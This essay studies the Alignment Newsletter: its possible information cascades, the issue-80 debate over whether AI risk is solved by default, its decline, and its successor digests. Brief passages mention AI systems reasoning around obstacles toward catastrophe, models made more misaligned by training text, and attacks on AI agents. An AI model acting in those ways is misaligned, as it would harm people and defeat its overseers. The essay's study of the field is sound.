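The newsletter's influence is hard to separate from that of Miles's video, because Miles also recorded the newsletter's audio edition. He may well have used issue 58 to prepare the video, in which case Shah's newsletter indirectly influenced its viewers. He may also have worked from the paper instead, and the video's popularity doesn't show which source he used.

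Reference lists would not settle whether the newsletter spread a term, even if someone checked every one, because an academic who first read about mesa-optimization there will correctly cite Hubinger and colleagues instead. An acknowledgement would be better evidence, as would an author's statement that he first met the term in the newsletter. It would also help to find a later paper that repeated one of the newsletter's distinctive examples or mistakes. If Shah had misdescribed a result and the paper contained the same misdescription, the error probably came from him.

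A researcher could still compare the terms Shah explained with terms he skipped, drawn from posts with similar scores, dates and subjects, to see which group appeared more often in arXiv papers by people who did not post on the forums. The summary database lists what he covered, and the forums contain hundreds of posts he did not cover. Matching on scores would only partly control for his good judgement, because he may have spotted promise that voters missed.

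The mailing list would allow a sharper test. It should show when each person subscribed, so one could check whether authors began using a term soon after they joined. This would require Shah's agreement and handling the private data of more than 2,000 people. In 2019, when people might still have remembered, it would have been easier to survey them about where they first came across the term.

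## Whether readers adopted one person's opinions

In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah wrote that the newsletter could do harm in many ways, but that only one, an information cascade, seemed important enough to consider. Nearly everyone in the field was reading the newsletter, so they might all come to believe something just because they had seen it in an issue. Each of them would then notice that everyone else believed it too, and become far too confident in it.

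### How copied opinions add up

The term comes from economics. Two papers from 1992 modelled people who choose one after another and can see what earlier people chose, but not why. In Abhijit Banerjee's example, a hundred people choose between restaurants A and B. Everyone initially thinks A is very slightly more likely to be better, and each person also has a private tip. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person with the only tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A. That tip cancels her own tip for B, so she falls back on the slight initial preference and also goes to A. The third person learns nothing from her choice, because she would have gone to A whatever her tip was. He is in the same position as she was, and all hundred end up in A.

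Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch worked out how often people who copy one another settle on the wrong option when two options start out equally likely to be right. Suppose each person's private information is right 70 per cent of the time, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin. The first two people both choose correctly with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, and both choose wrongly with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. Otherwise they disagree, their choices cancel out, and the next pair starts again. Once a pair agrees, everyone after them copies their choice. The probability that the crowd settles on the wrong option is therefore 0.195 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25 per cent.

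A careful member of that crowd would know that the others were copying, and would give the popular option about a 75 per cent chance of being right no matter how many people had chosen it. Shah was worried about less careful people who don't realize this.

Suppose his opinions on some kind of question are right 70 per cent of the time. A reader has no view on a claim, so she gives it a probability of 0.5. If she reads in an issue that Shah believes it, she should move to 0.70:

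(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.70

Now suppose that she missed the issue, and five colleagues tell her that the claim is true. If each of them had judged it alone and was right 70 per cent of the time, all five would say so with probability 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168 if it were true and 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024 if it were false. She would then conclude:

0.168 ÷ (0.168 + 0.0024) ≈ 0.99

But if all five got their opinion from the same issue, she has heard one opinion five times, and her confidence should still be 0.70. She thinks the chance that the claim is false is between 1 and 2 per cent, when it is really 30 per cent. None of her colleagues did anything wrong, and each may have sensibly stopped at 0.70.

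Real cases will fall somewhere in between. If two of the five had checked the claim themselves, she would have three independent opinions, and the right answer would be about 0.93. So the danger depends on whether people check what they pass on and whether listeners know where it came from. In issue 153, Shah warned readers that Koch and Langosco's account of inner alignment had come partly from him.

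### The rule against strong criticism

Shah's signed opinions showed subscribers whose judgement they were reading, but this did not help the colleagues they repeated it to.

He also tried to give space to views he disagreed with, and he decided at the start not to publish strong criticism of any particular piece of research. He wanted to avoid cascades, and to avoid alienating people even when the criticism was accurate. He also expected about 90 per cent of his negative impressions to improve once he had talked to the authors. He thought this should be true of any summarizer, because authors have intuitions, left out of the paper, about why their approach will be useful.

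The 90 per cent figure is less convincing than it sounds because Shah did not say how much his opinion would improve. He might have gone from thinking a paper was bad to thinking it was mediocre. His opinions were also supposed to correct the authors' optimism. Talking to them may have given him facts he was missing, or it may have made it awkward to keep thinking badly of their work. If he could predict the change so confidently, he could have raised his opinion in advance and published the corrected version.

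He put his harsher remarks in the version of the newsletter that only CHAI received, or made them on the Alignment Forum, by email or in person. He admitted that not saying everything he believed made him more likely to say false things by accident, give people wrong impressions, or otherwise make it harder to get to the truth. He considered disagreement one of the main ways that researchers make progress, but holding it back troubled him less because they could disagree elsewhere. He also expected to lose some readers, since arguments are more interesting than dry summaries, and he did not know whether that was good or bad.

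The rule guarded against only one kind of mistake. If Shah wrongly thought a line of research was hopeless, most subscribers never heard his opinion and could not copy it, but if he wrongly thought it was promising, they read his opinion in full. Subscribers who did not know about the rule might also have taken a polite entry for mild approval. His colleagues at CHAI heard more of his real opinions, so they were better informed but also more exposed to his errors, though they could easily ask him to explain.

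### How big the risk was

In 2019, Shah was "not too worried" that readers would adopt his opinions. He thought the newsletter contained so much that some readers would inevitably forget any given idea, so only big ideas that he repeated often could spread widely. The most obvious one was his opposition to what he called the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm, roughly the view that a system far more capable than people will pursue a fixed goal at their expense. After a year of the newsletter, that view was still not rare among researchers. He would also have been really surprised if existing researchers accepted a big idea solely because others did, though he thought they might give it too much weight.

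One reader thought the risk was even lower, and gave several reasons in the comments:

- The newsletter makes it clear that the opinion is Shah's and differs from the authors' own. Shah replied that the same is true of journalism, and people still agree uncritically with journalists. Those people are mostly not experts, but he worried about researchers who were reading about areas other than their own.
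- If a field makes progress, people will come to agree on some of what the newsletter contains. Shah hoped that they would agree with him when he was right. He was asking about the times when he was wrong.
- People in this field are unusually alert to cascades. Shah seems to have found this the most reassuring, but he did not feel confident that it was enough.

The same reader suggested having several people write opinions, and thought that two different opinions on one paper would probably stop a cascade about it altogether. The arithmetic supports this, because if two people who are each right 70 per cent of the time disagree, a reader is back at even odds. But the opinions have to differ, and Flo Dorner and Shah both liked *Natural Adversarial Examples* when they commented on it.

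Another reader, a relative layperson, found the differences between the views in the papers and the opinions in the newsletter very useful for getting a sense of the field. Shah would have wanted people to read him this way, but this is one person's account.

These arguments became weaker over time. By 2021 more than half of the contributors had stopped writing, and Shah was choosing articles partly because they fitted his own view of alignment. Subscribers could reject every opinion he wrote and still regularly receive research that made his view look like the natural one. This is close to the repetition of big ideas that he had said would be worrying.

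His point about existing researchers doesn't cover newcomers either, since they had no earlier views to weigh against his. The survival of the Bostrom/Yudkowsky view in 2019 may only show that he had not changed the minds of people who already held it.

### The argument over issue 80

Issue 80, from around the start of 2020, is the best place to see how readers reacted to one of Shah's big ideas. It is titled "Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists" (people who give great moral weight to the far future). Shah's list of issues shows 95 comments on it, compared with 20 on the next most discussed, issue 156.

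Shah summarized four conversations that AI Impacts had held with researchers who expected AI safety to be solved "by default", and he told readers that he was one of the four. He found that all of them were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk and thought sudden jumps in AI capabilities were unlikely. They expected the problem to be easier to solve once people knew more about it, and machine-learning researchers to try to fix it as the evidence grew.

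| Researcher | A main reason for optimism | Estimate or recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | The argument for disaster can fail at several points | AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, or 5% with concerted effort |
| Rohin Shah | Researchers will see problems in advance, and nobody wants to build a misaligned system | About 90% chance that AI causes no existential catastrophe without extra work by longtermists |
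| Robin Hanson, an economist | Progress comes in small steps and will probably take centuries | About a hundred people should pay attention to the problem for now |
| Adam Gleave | Researchers will work on safety when it no longer seems premature | About 10% chance that the problem is as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view |

AI Impacts approached the four people because they were optimistic, so their shared optimism shows very little. The overlap in their reasons is more informative, though Gleave and Shah were colleagues at CHAI and had probably influenced each other.

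Shah's 90 per cent also depends heavily on his belief that AI will improve gradually. He had put the chance of disaster at 70 per cent if there were a sudden jump, though with much less confidence than his other estimates. The two figures are consistent only if he gave a sudden jump at most about a 14 per cent chance (0.1 ÷ 0.7). A reader who accepted the 70 per cent but thought a jump had an even chance of happening should have put the risk at 35 per cent or more, not the 10 per cent that Shah's overall estimate implies.

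Several commenters questioned such assumptions. Christiano had argued that few things can each destroy 10 per cent of the future's value, because otherwise there would be nothing left. (A hundred of them would leave about one part in 38,000.) One commenter did not see why anyone should assume that much was left. The reply was that most of the expected value lies in the possible worlds that are robust, so people should act as though they live in one. Someone else compared this to falling from a 90-storey building, where most of the remaining expected value is in the cases where there is a net, but that does not make a net likely. Ngo accepted the argument as a guide to action but thought the summary would mislead readers into taking it for an ordinary probability. Shah added a pointer in the text of the issue to one of the comments.

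Another dispute was about whether machine-learning researchers would fix problems or just patch them. Shah asked for a case where a patch had caused real harm, and a commenter cited the investigators' report on the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. The commenter read it as showing that the software could not reliably tell safe situations from unsafe ones, and that the engineers had worked around this without solving it. Shah agreed that this was evidence against his position. The commenter also mentioned a medical algorithm that had distributed extra care badly because its designers gave it the wrong objective. Shah had not heard of it. He then revised his prediction, saying researchers would take such failures more seriously if they believed human-level AI was near and saw a system "deliberately" do something its makers did not want.

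The longest technical argument was about sudden jumps. One commenter imagined a laboratory spending $1 billion on an automated search for better network designs and finding one that produced human-level AI. Shah thought that a $100 million search would already have found something almost as good. If designs were random draws between 0 and 1, the best of 100 would score about 0.990 on average and the best of 1,000 about 0.999, so spending ten times as much would add very little. The commenter answered that real searches are not random draws and that a search might get lucky. Shah replied that nearly good designs are more common than good ones, so the smaller search should find those first.

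Wentworth agreed that people could probably learn from their mistakes if there was no jump, but he expected AI systems to gain at least some kind of decisive advantage early on. Shah said most of his own arguments did not work if there was a jump. Another commenter pointed out that gradual progress can still be fast, so researchers might all adopt one alignment method, discover a deep flaw in it as systems became more capable, and have no time to develop another. Shah found this plausible and said such cases were why his estimate was 90 per cent rather than 95 or 99.

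These commenters clearly did not adopt Shah's opinions just because he had published them, and they got him to concede several points. But most of the comments came from a fairly small number of forum regulars, including Shah, who already had firm views on AI risk. The issue also made a provocative claim about the question they cared about most. An opinion on a paper about image classifiers would not have drawn the same scrutiny. Newcomers and researchers from other areas, who were most likely to take Shah's word, may have read issue 80 and accepted the 90 per cent without commenting. Finding out would have required asking them what probability they gave and how they had arrived at it.

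Wei Dai asked why AI companies would not play down warnings as energy companies had done with climate change. Shah answered that energy executives were not personally in much danger from climate change, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. Shah later mentioned that over the past week he had become less optimistic about competition between developers, mostly after talking to people who worked on AI governance. By then, subscribers had already received his original estimate by email.

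## Why the newsletter stopped and what has replaced it

Shah spent about 15 hours on each issue of the newsletter, and arguing with commenters, as he did under issue 80, took additional time. In April 2019 he estimated the total time per issue at 15 to 20 hours, including the two to five that Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks contributed.

Rohin Shah spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter in its first year. He counted only 300 to 400 of those hours as extra work, because he would have read and summarized many of the papers for himself anyway. That was about as much time as he had spent on two of his research projects combined, including the resulting papers, blog posts and talks.

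An issue took him about as long at the end of the year as at the beginning, but the time the newsletter added to his week had roughly doubled, from four or five hours to eight or ten, because he was less keen to read a lot of papers than when he started. So less of the work benefited his own research, although readers were getting at least as much from it.

By August, when Shah asked for contributors, the newsletter was coming out only every other week. He said he was spending less time on it because he was more optimistic about his other work and because reading papers had become less useful to him than when he started. He also told a reader that a full-time researcher like himself probably did more good by doing research than by summarizing other people's.

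### Paid help

Shah asked new writers to commit to about 20 summaries each, at least four of them in the first month. Applicants wrote a trial summary and opinion, which he expected to take one to four hours. He thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that the arrangement would become permanent. He was not sure about paying the writers, since the paperwork and tax might cancel out the time he saved.

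Within about five weeks Shah had settled the question of pay. On 28 September CHAI reported that the newsletter had eight active summarizers, that everyone who helped could be paid, and that new members applied through a formal process. The newsletter soon returned to a weekly schedule, and Shah spent less time on it. Training the contributors was easier than he had expected.

Most of them did not stay long. By April 2021 nine people besides Shah could in theory write for the newsletter, six of whom had joined after the call. More than half of the nine had stopped, and the rest wrote only occasionally. Shah didn't regard this as a failure, because most of the new people had done what he asked and written a fair number of good summaries before they stopped.

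The commitment he asked for was small compared with what the newsletter needed, since six people writing 20 summaries each would fill only about twelve issues of ten items. To keep the arrangement going, he would have had to recruit regularly. He chose not to, because by then he wanted to write fewer, longer entries about his own view of alignment. The choice suited his plans, but it left the newsletter dependent on his free time and enthusiasm.

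Some readers had foreseen the problem. In 2019 one of them suggested giving the newsletter a small organization of its own, funded by a grant or paying subscribers, and thought that editing it could become a full-time job. The reader added that an independent publisher would also spare subscribers the worry that they were getting one laboratory's spin. Shah thought an organization would have a high fixed cost and little benefit. He thought that working on the newsletter full time would make it about twice as long, and he was pretty sure people already did not read all of it.

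Two early contributors became well known in the field. Ngo later worked at OpenAI for several years. Hendrycks went on to lead the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, and started his own newsletter. Shah had help with publishing from Georg Arndt of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and Sawyer Bernath of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research groups. This gave Shah more time to write, but he still had to write the opinions himself.

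### The last issues

The known issue dates show when the newsletter slowed down. The dates for issues 171 and 172 are for the audio edition and come from Shah's podcast feed.

| Issues | Period | Weeks per issue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 58 | April 2018 to June 2019 | 1.1 |
| 58 to 74 | June to November 2019 | 1.3 |
| 74 to 145 | November 2019 to April 2021 | 1.0 |
| 145 to 163 | April to September 2021 | 1.2 |
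| 163 to 171 | September 2021 to January 2022 | 2.4 |
| 171 to 172 | January to July 2022 | 23 |
| 172 to 173 | July 2022 | 2 |

In 2021, Shah could not understand why he had reached only issue 145 when a weekly newsletter would have reached 157. He did not remember the first slowdown, when he went fortnightly in the summer of 2019, and found the explanation in his own call for contributors.

Rohin Shah moved to DeepMind in the autumn of 2020 but published almost every week until the following April. The main slowdown came about a year after he changed jobs, so the move alone does not explain the newsletter's decline.

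Issue 171, in January 2022, opened with two long forum debates. In the first, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that any AI system able to produce plans that change the world must reason about consequences and look for ways around obstacles. He expected catastrophe by default because developers select systems for impressive results, which does not control what the plans aim at. Ngo replied, among other things, that AI systems might help with alignment research without making long-term plans in the real world.

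Shah agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger of such reasoning but was more optimistic. He thought partial safety measures would raise the level of intelligence at which a system becomes deadly, perhaps by enough, and that developers might give the system a good enough goal without much effort. He also expected developers to coordinate to some extent to avoid the riskiest things. He wished he and Yudkowsky had spent more of the debate on whether an AI system could do useful alignment research without being dangerous, because he thought much of their disagreement depended on it.

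The next issue, number 172, did not come out until July. Shah opened it by apologizing for the long hiatus and said he had been really busy and, "realistically", a bit tired of writing the newsletter. He intended to go back to it but would not promise a weekly schedule. The issue had no research summaries, only announcements and nine job advertisements. Four of the nine came from universities, including one from Sam Bowman's group at New York University, which was hiring for practical alignment work on language models.

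The main announcement was the Inverse Scaling Prize, which offered $250,000 for tasks that language models get worse at as they get larger. Entrants needed only at least 300 examples and did not have to program. Shah explained that the prize mattered for alignment because a model trained to predict the next word may get better at prediction and worse at what people want, and these tasks would show where that happens.

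### Issue 173

Issue 173 returned to the old format about two weeks later. Shah led with two DeepMind papers on language models. The first, on a family of models called Gopher, included a result relevant to the prize. Larger Gopher models did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to make larger models do worse.

The second paper was about how a developer with a fixed amount of computing power should divide it between a bigger model and more training text. Shah reasoned that the computation C used in training is proportional to the number of parameters N times the amount of data D, because every piece of text passes through every parameter. So if the best N grows as C to the power a, and the best D as C to the power b, a and b must add up to 1.

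To find a, the researchers fixed the amount of computation and trained models of different sizes, each on as much data as the budget allowed. They fitted a U-shaped curve to the errors, and its lowest point gave the best size for that budget. Repeating this for other budgets gave a = 0.49, and two other methods gave 0.5 and 0.46. With a and b both at 0.5, a developer with ten times the computing power should use about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the data, since 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2. The older estimate, a = 0.74 and b = 0.26, would have meant 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the data. The team tested its result by training Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on four times as much data. Chinchilla used the same amount of training computation as Gopher and did better across a wide range of tests.

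In the opinion, Shah asked what this meant for forecasts of transformative AI. If the same computing power can produce more capable systems than people thought, powerful systems should arrive sooner. But the biological-anchors forecast, which he had covered in issue 121, estimates how large a network must be and then how much computation it takes to train it. A network of a given size now needs more data and therefore more computation, so updating only the training estimate would push the forecast later. He wasn't sure whether the other estimates should change too.

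This is a good example of what Shah could do for forum readers. He connected a laboratory's engineering result to a forecast they had been arguing about, and showed that it could shift the forecast in either direction. But his readers had probably already heard about both papers, since the Gopher paper came out in December 2021 and the Chinchilla paper in March 2022. The summary also calls existing models "overtrained", which must be a slip, because the finding was that developers had made them too large and trained them on too little text.

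Two other papers in the issue also came from DeepMind, one on the social harms of language models and one on agents that learn by watching an expert. Shah now worked there and was giving his opinion on his employer's work. He had warned readers to allow for this, but he could no longer offer the outsider's judgement that he had once called the newsletter's key feature.

### No announcement

Shah does not seem to have publicly announced the end of the newsletter. In May 2026, his Effective Altruism Forum profile still said that he used it to summarize and comment on recent work. His LessWrong page for the series still called it a weekly publication in July 2026, four years after the last issue.

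He had planned a more orderly ending. In 2019 he wrote that projects should not run in "fits and starts" that depend on their author's motivation. For that reason he had committed at the start to at least six months of issues, and after that he kept a rolling three-month commitment. If he decided to stop, he would continue for another three months and work out what should happen to the newsletter afterwards. The commitment applied as long as most other people found the newsletter valuable. He did not repeat the commitment in 2021, and he may have dropped it by 2022.

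He made it because he thought people have only a limited willingness to try new things. If two to five earlier alignment newsletters had fizzled out, he thought, readers would have expected his to fail too and would not have subscribed. By the same argument, the way his newsletter faded may have made things slightly harder for the people who came after him.

The newsletter most likely ended because he was busy and tired of it, as he said in issue 172. In 2019 he was already spending more than half of his newsletter time on work he would not have done for himself, and had decided that his research mattered more, which makes this explanation more convincing. Without a closing statement, though, there is no way to tell whether he decided to stop or just never got round to issue 174.

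### What a successor would have to do

A full replacement would have to find new papers and posts, cover both literatures, offer an outsider's signed opinion, keep a searchable record, appear regularly and introduce newcomers to the field. Many publications now do one or two of these jobs. The database remains useful for work from 2018 to 2022 but does not cover anything newer.

### The first successors

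Hendrycks started the *ML Safety Newsletter* in about 2021, before Shah stopped the *Alignment Newsletter*, so it was never simply a replacement. It covers machine-learning safety research and has come out irregularly. Alice Blair now writes it. Blair posted issue 17 on LessWrong in November 2025, issue 18 in January 2026 and issue 19 on 12 March 2026. This is about one issue every two months, faster than the average since the newsletter began.

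An entry typically opens with a one-line result, such as that language models can forecast world events about as accurately as prediction markets, and then describes the paper. The newsletter mixes judgement into the summaries. In its entry on ART, a test of attacks on AI agents, the Center for AI Safety said that readers could not trust leading models without additional layers of defence. Shah would have put such a remark in a separate paragraph under his own name, so that readers could see whether it came from the researchers or the newsletter.

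Several other people tried to provide similar summaries in 2022. Apart Research, a non-profit that runs short research competitions, produced the *ML Safety Updates*, but its newsletter later seemed to be on hiatus. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, posted a handful of roundups of recent papers on LessWrong before stopping, with the fourth devoted to inductive biases. According to *Newsletters*, the site's page for such posts, by Multicore and Shah, Pope's first roundup got 122 points, while issue 102 of Shah's newsletter has 38. LessWrong readers apparently wanted someone to select papers for them, although scores from different years are hard to compare.

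Rethink Priorities, a research organization, took on the forum half of the work, supporting weekly summaries of the top posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for about eight months. The writer then moved to an AI governance role there, and the project paused for a planned four to six months while she looked for a successor. The summaries don't appear to have resumed.

These projects ended much as Shah's did. Summarizing other people's research takes a lot of time, and people who understand it well enough to do so usually get the chance to do something else.

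### What runs now

In 2026, most of the regular digests cover only papers. The closest to Shah's in spirit is a monthly selection by Johannes Gasteiger, which includes his own opinions. Gasteiger works on alignment science at Anthropic, according to his Bluesky profile. In *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Gasteiger (2024) said that he leaves out LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts. He recommended the series to people who mainly follow the forum and "might otherwise miss outside research", one of the two groups Shah wrote for.

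Each issue of Gasteiger's *AI Safety at the Frontier* opens with results stated in a sentence or two. The issue for January 2026 reports that discussion of AI in the training text makes models more misaligned, while adding invented documents about well-behaved AI cuts misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 per cent. The newsletter directory Reletter listed 29 issues and none in the four months after that one, so Gasteiger may have stopped too.

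Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on alignment at Google DeepMind, sends out *AI Safety Papers*, a roughly weekly digest of new arXiv papers. It came out on 12 of the 19 Fridays from 25 April to 29 August 2025. According to Reletter, it had reached 62 issues by the spring of 2026 and was still running. Dotiwalla also keeps a full list of the papers, which partly replaces Shah's spreadsheet.

Some of the others are machine-written. *The Guardrail* is a free site, launched with a small grant from the training organization BlueDot Impact, whose maker wanted to keep up without scanning hundreds of abstracts by hand. Every day a language model picks out the new arXiv papers relevant to AI safety, sorts them into ten areas and summarizes each abstract in a sentence or two. It also ranks a weekly top ten by significance and novelty. The maker says the model's judgement is not perfect but catches most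 things.

Readers do not always want such a digest. SaferAI, a French non-profit, had a language model summarize two or three papers a fortnight, then had people select and lightly edit the summaries. It dropped the format after at least eight issues because it was "not bringing that much value to our readers", according to the announcement quoted in Reletter's *Navigating AI Risks*. Language models make summaries easy to produce, but by then readers could also ask one for a summary themselves.

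Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety is the only publication that regularly covers both literatures. For the third review, in 2025, Arb went through every arXiv paper on alignment, every Alignment Forum post and a year of Twitter. The review lists about 800 links by research programme, with the standing criticisms of each programme and the names of people working on it, and is also available as a spreadsheet. The reviewers wanted to help newcomers navigate the field and to track what did not work out. They say that they are not specialists in most of it, that they spent only about two hours on each entry, and that the review is "still too long to read". It is close to the yearly overview that a reader asked Shah for in 2019.

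Other publications are for a wider audience. Zvi Mowshowitz, who comments at length on AI news, wrote nine of the 15 posts at the top of LessWrong's newsletter page. The Center for AI Safety also publishes the *AI Safety Newsletter*, which requires no technical background and has recently had headlines about elections, lawsuits and regulation. The center refers readers who want "highly technical safety news" to the *ML Safety Newsletter*. The *AI Safety Newsletter* had passed its 80th issue by the autumn of 2026, while the *ML Safety Newsletter* had reached its 19th that March.

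| Publication | Covers | Opinions | Searchable record | How often | For newcomers | Latest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Newsletter | papers and forum posts | signed, separate | spreadsheet with summaries | mostly weekly | some use, though technical | July 2022 |
| *ML Safety Newsletter* | papers | mixed into summaries | back issues | every few months | technical | March 2026 |
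| *ML Safety Updates* | research news | few | back issues | weekly for a time | short and accessible | about 2022 |
| Pope's roundups | papers | yes | back issues | a handful in all | technical | ended |
| Rethink Priorities' summaries | forum posts | no | back issues | weekly | yes | about 2023 |
| Gasteiger's highlights | papers | mainly in the selection | back issues | monthly | technical | January 2026 |
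| Dotiwalla's digest | papers | few | list of papers | most weeks | technical | spring 2026 |
| The Guardrail | papers | by a language model | tagged website | weekly | short summaries | May 2026 |
| Arb Research's review | papers and forum posts | collects criticisms | spreadsheet | yearly | a stated aim | 2025 |

No successor combines coverage of both forum and academic research with a named person's opinions and a frequent schedule. Someone who subscribed to Gasteiger and Dotiwalla and looked through the annual review would probably find more relevant papers than Shah's subscribers did, but fewer explanations of how forum and academic research bear on each other.

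### How much was lost

Few people seem to have written publicly that they miss the newsletter. The closest thing to such a statement is the high rating that a handful of paid researchers gave it in the June 2022 survey, just before it ended. Gasteiger and the maker of The Guardrail later described needs that the newsletter had met, but didn't mention it. The lack of such statements is weak evidence that the loss was small, since Shah's readers hardly ever commented even while he was writing it.

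The loss may have been small partly because laboratories began to explain their own work to the forums. Dragan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, where Shah works, wrote a recap for the Alignment Forum of what their safety team had done, why, and how important they thought it was, so that others could build on it. They could describe their results more accurately than a stranger could, but they were also judging their own work. Gasteiger and Dotiwalla also work for large laboratories, though they cover other people's papers.

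Universities also had less need for a go-between. By July 2022, several academic groups were advertising alignment jobs in Shah's newsletter. A doctoral student in one of these groups could learn about forum ideas from a supervisor or colleague.

The strongest argument is that the field came to produce more papers than one person could sort. Shah said in 2019 that he could decide in about five minutes whether an article belonged in the newsletter. Kirchner and colleagues counted over 400 alignment articles a year, or about eight a week, which he could sort in 40 minutes. The Guardrail's eleven weekly issues from mid-January to the end of March 2026 each drew on between 664 and 1,352 papers, with an average of 883. At the same rate, sorting that many would take Shah about 74 hours a week. In one week of May, The Guardrail covered 2,591 papers, which would take 216 hours to sort, more than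 the 168 hours in a week.

These totals exaggerate the difficulty. A person can reject most papers from their titles, and at half a minute each, 883 papers would take a little over seven hours. The Guardrail also includes papers on broad criteria, so its total is not directly comparable to a careful count of alignment articles. Arb Research considered about 800 links enough for a whole year, or about 15 a week, not far above the ten items in some of Shah's longer issues. One editor can no longer read everything, but Shah had already stopped trying by 2021. An editor can still choose ten items and explain them well, which is more useful when there are more papers to choose from.

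Growth also changed the audience. Arb Research guesses that the laboratories' teams that adjust models after initial training employ the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense", well over twice Shah's 2019 estimate for the whole safety field. Many of them would not have counted as safety researchers in 2019 and have little reason to read about Cartesian frames. A newsletter for all of them would have to assume much less shared background than Shah's did.

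The loss was greatest for people who wanted to follow both forum and academic research without belonging to either community. Academic results now reach forum readers through several channels, but hardly anyone regularly explains forum research to machine-learning academics. The annual review lists it with little explanation. Shah's own summaries, though, had given academics few reasons to care about forum ideas, and there is little sign that many took them up, so the newsletter's end mostly removed an opportunity to reach academics.

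### Why before and after cannot settle it

Comparing the exchange between the two groups before and after July 2022 would not isolate the newsletter's effect, because OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 weeks after issue 173.

Researchers can't tell how the newsletter's end affected academic citations of forum posts just by comparing the numbers before and after, because they can't observe what would have happened if it had continued. Suppose that academics cited forum posts in 20 papers in the newsletter's last year and in 100 papers a year later (these numbers are invented). If ChatGPT would have raised the number to 120 with the newsletter still running, then the newsletter's end reduced it by 20, but if the number would have reached 100 either way, the end had no effect.

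The standard way to test whether the newsletter's end slowed exchange is to compare topics that Shah covered often, such as reward learning, with ones he often skipped, such as agent foundations. If exchange grew more slowly on the topics he covered after he stopped, his absence might be the reason. This only works if the two sets of topics would otherwise have grown at the same rate. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with human feedback, a form of reward learning, so many academics moved into the topics he had covered most. No similar product drew them to agent foundations. The comparison would probably show his topics growing quickly after he stopped, for reasons unrelated to him.

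There is also no clear date on which the newsletter ended. By late 2021 it had slowed to one issue every two to three weeks, and no issues came out for most of the first half of 2022. The slowdown was related to the field's growth. Shah had complained in 2019 that more articles were coming out than he could cover, and the growing field also gave him better things to do. If this growth helped end the newsletter and also changed how academics and forum authors dealt with each other, a correlation between the newsletter's end and those changes does not show that one caused the other.

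The 23-week gap between issues 171 and 172 is the most useful period for a test because it came before ChatGPT. Someone could check whether forum readers took longer to discuss academic papers from those months than similar papers from a year earlier. The answer would still be uncertain because the gap was short, the database stayed online throughout, and papers that appeared during it came from research begun while the newsletter was still arriving. Shah took no such break in 2020, when he was publishing every week and the field was small, though a gap then would have made a much better experiment.
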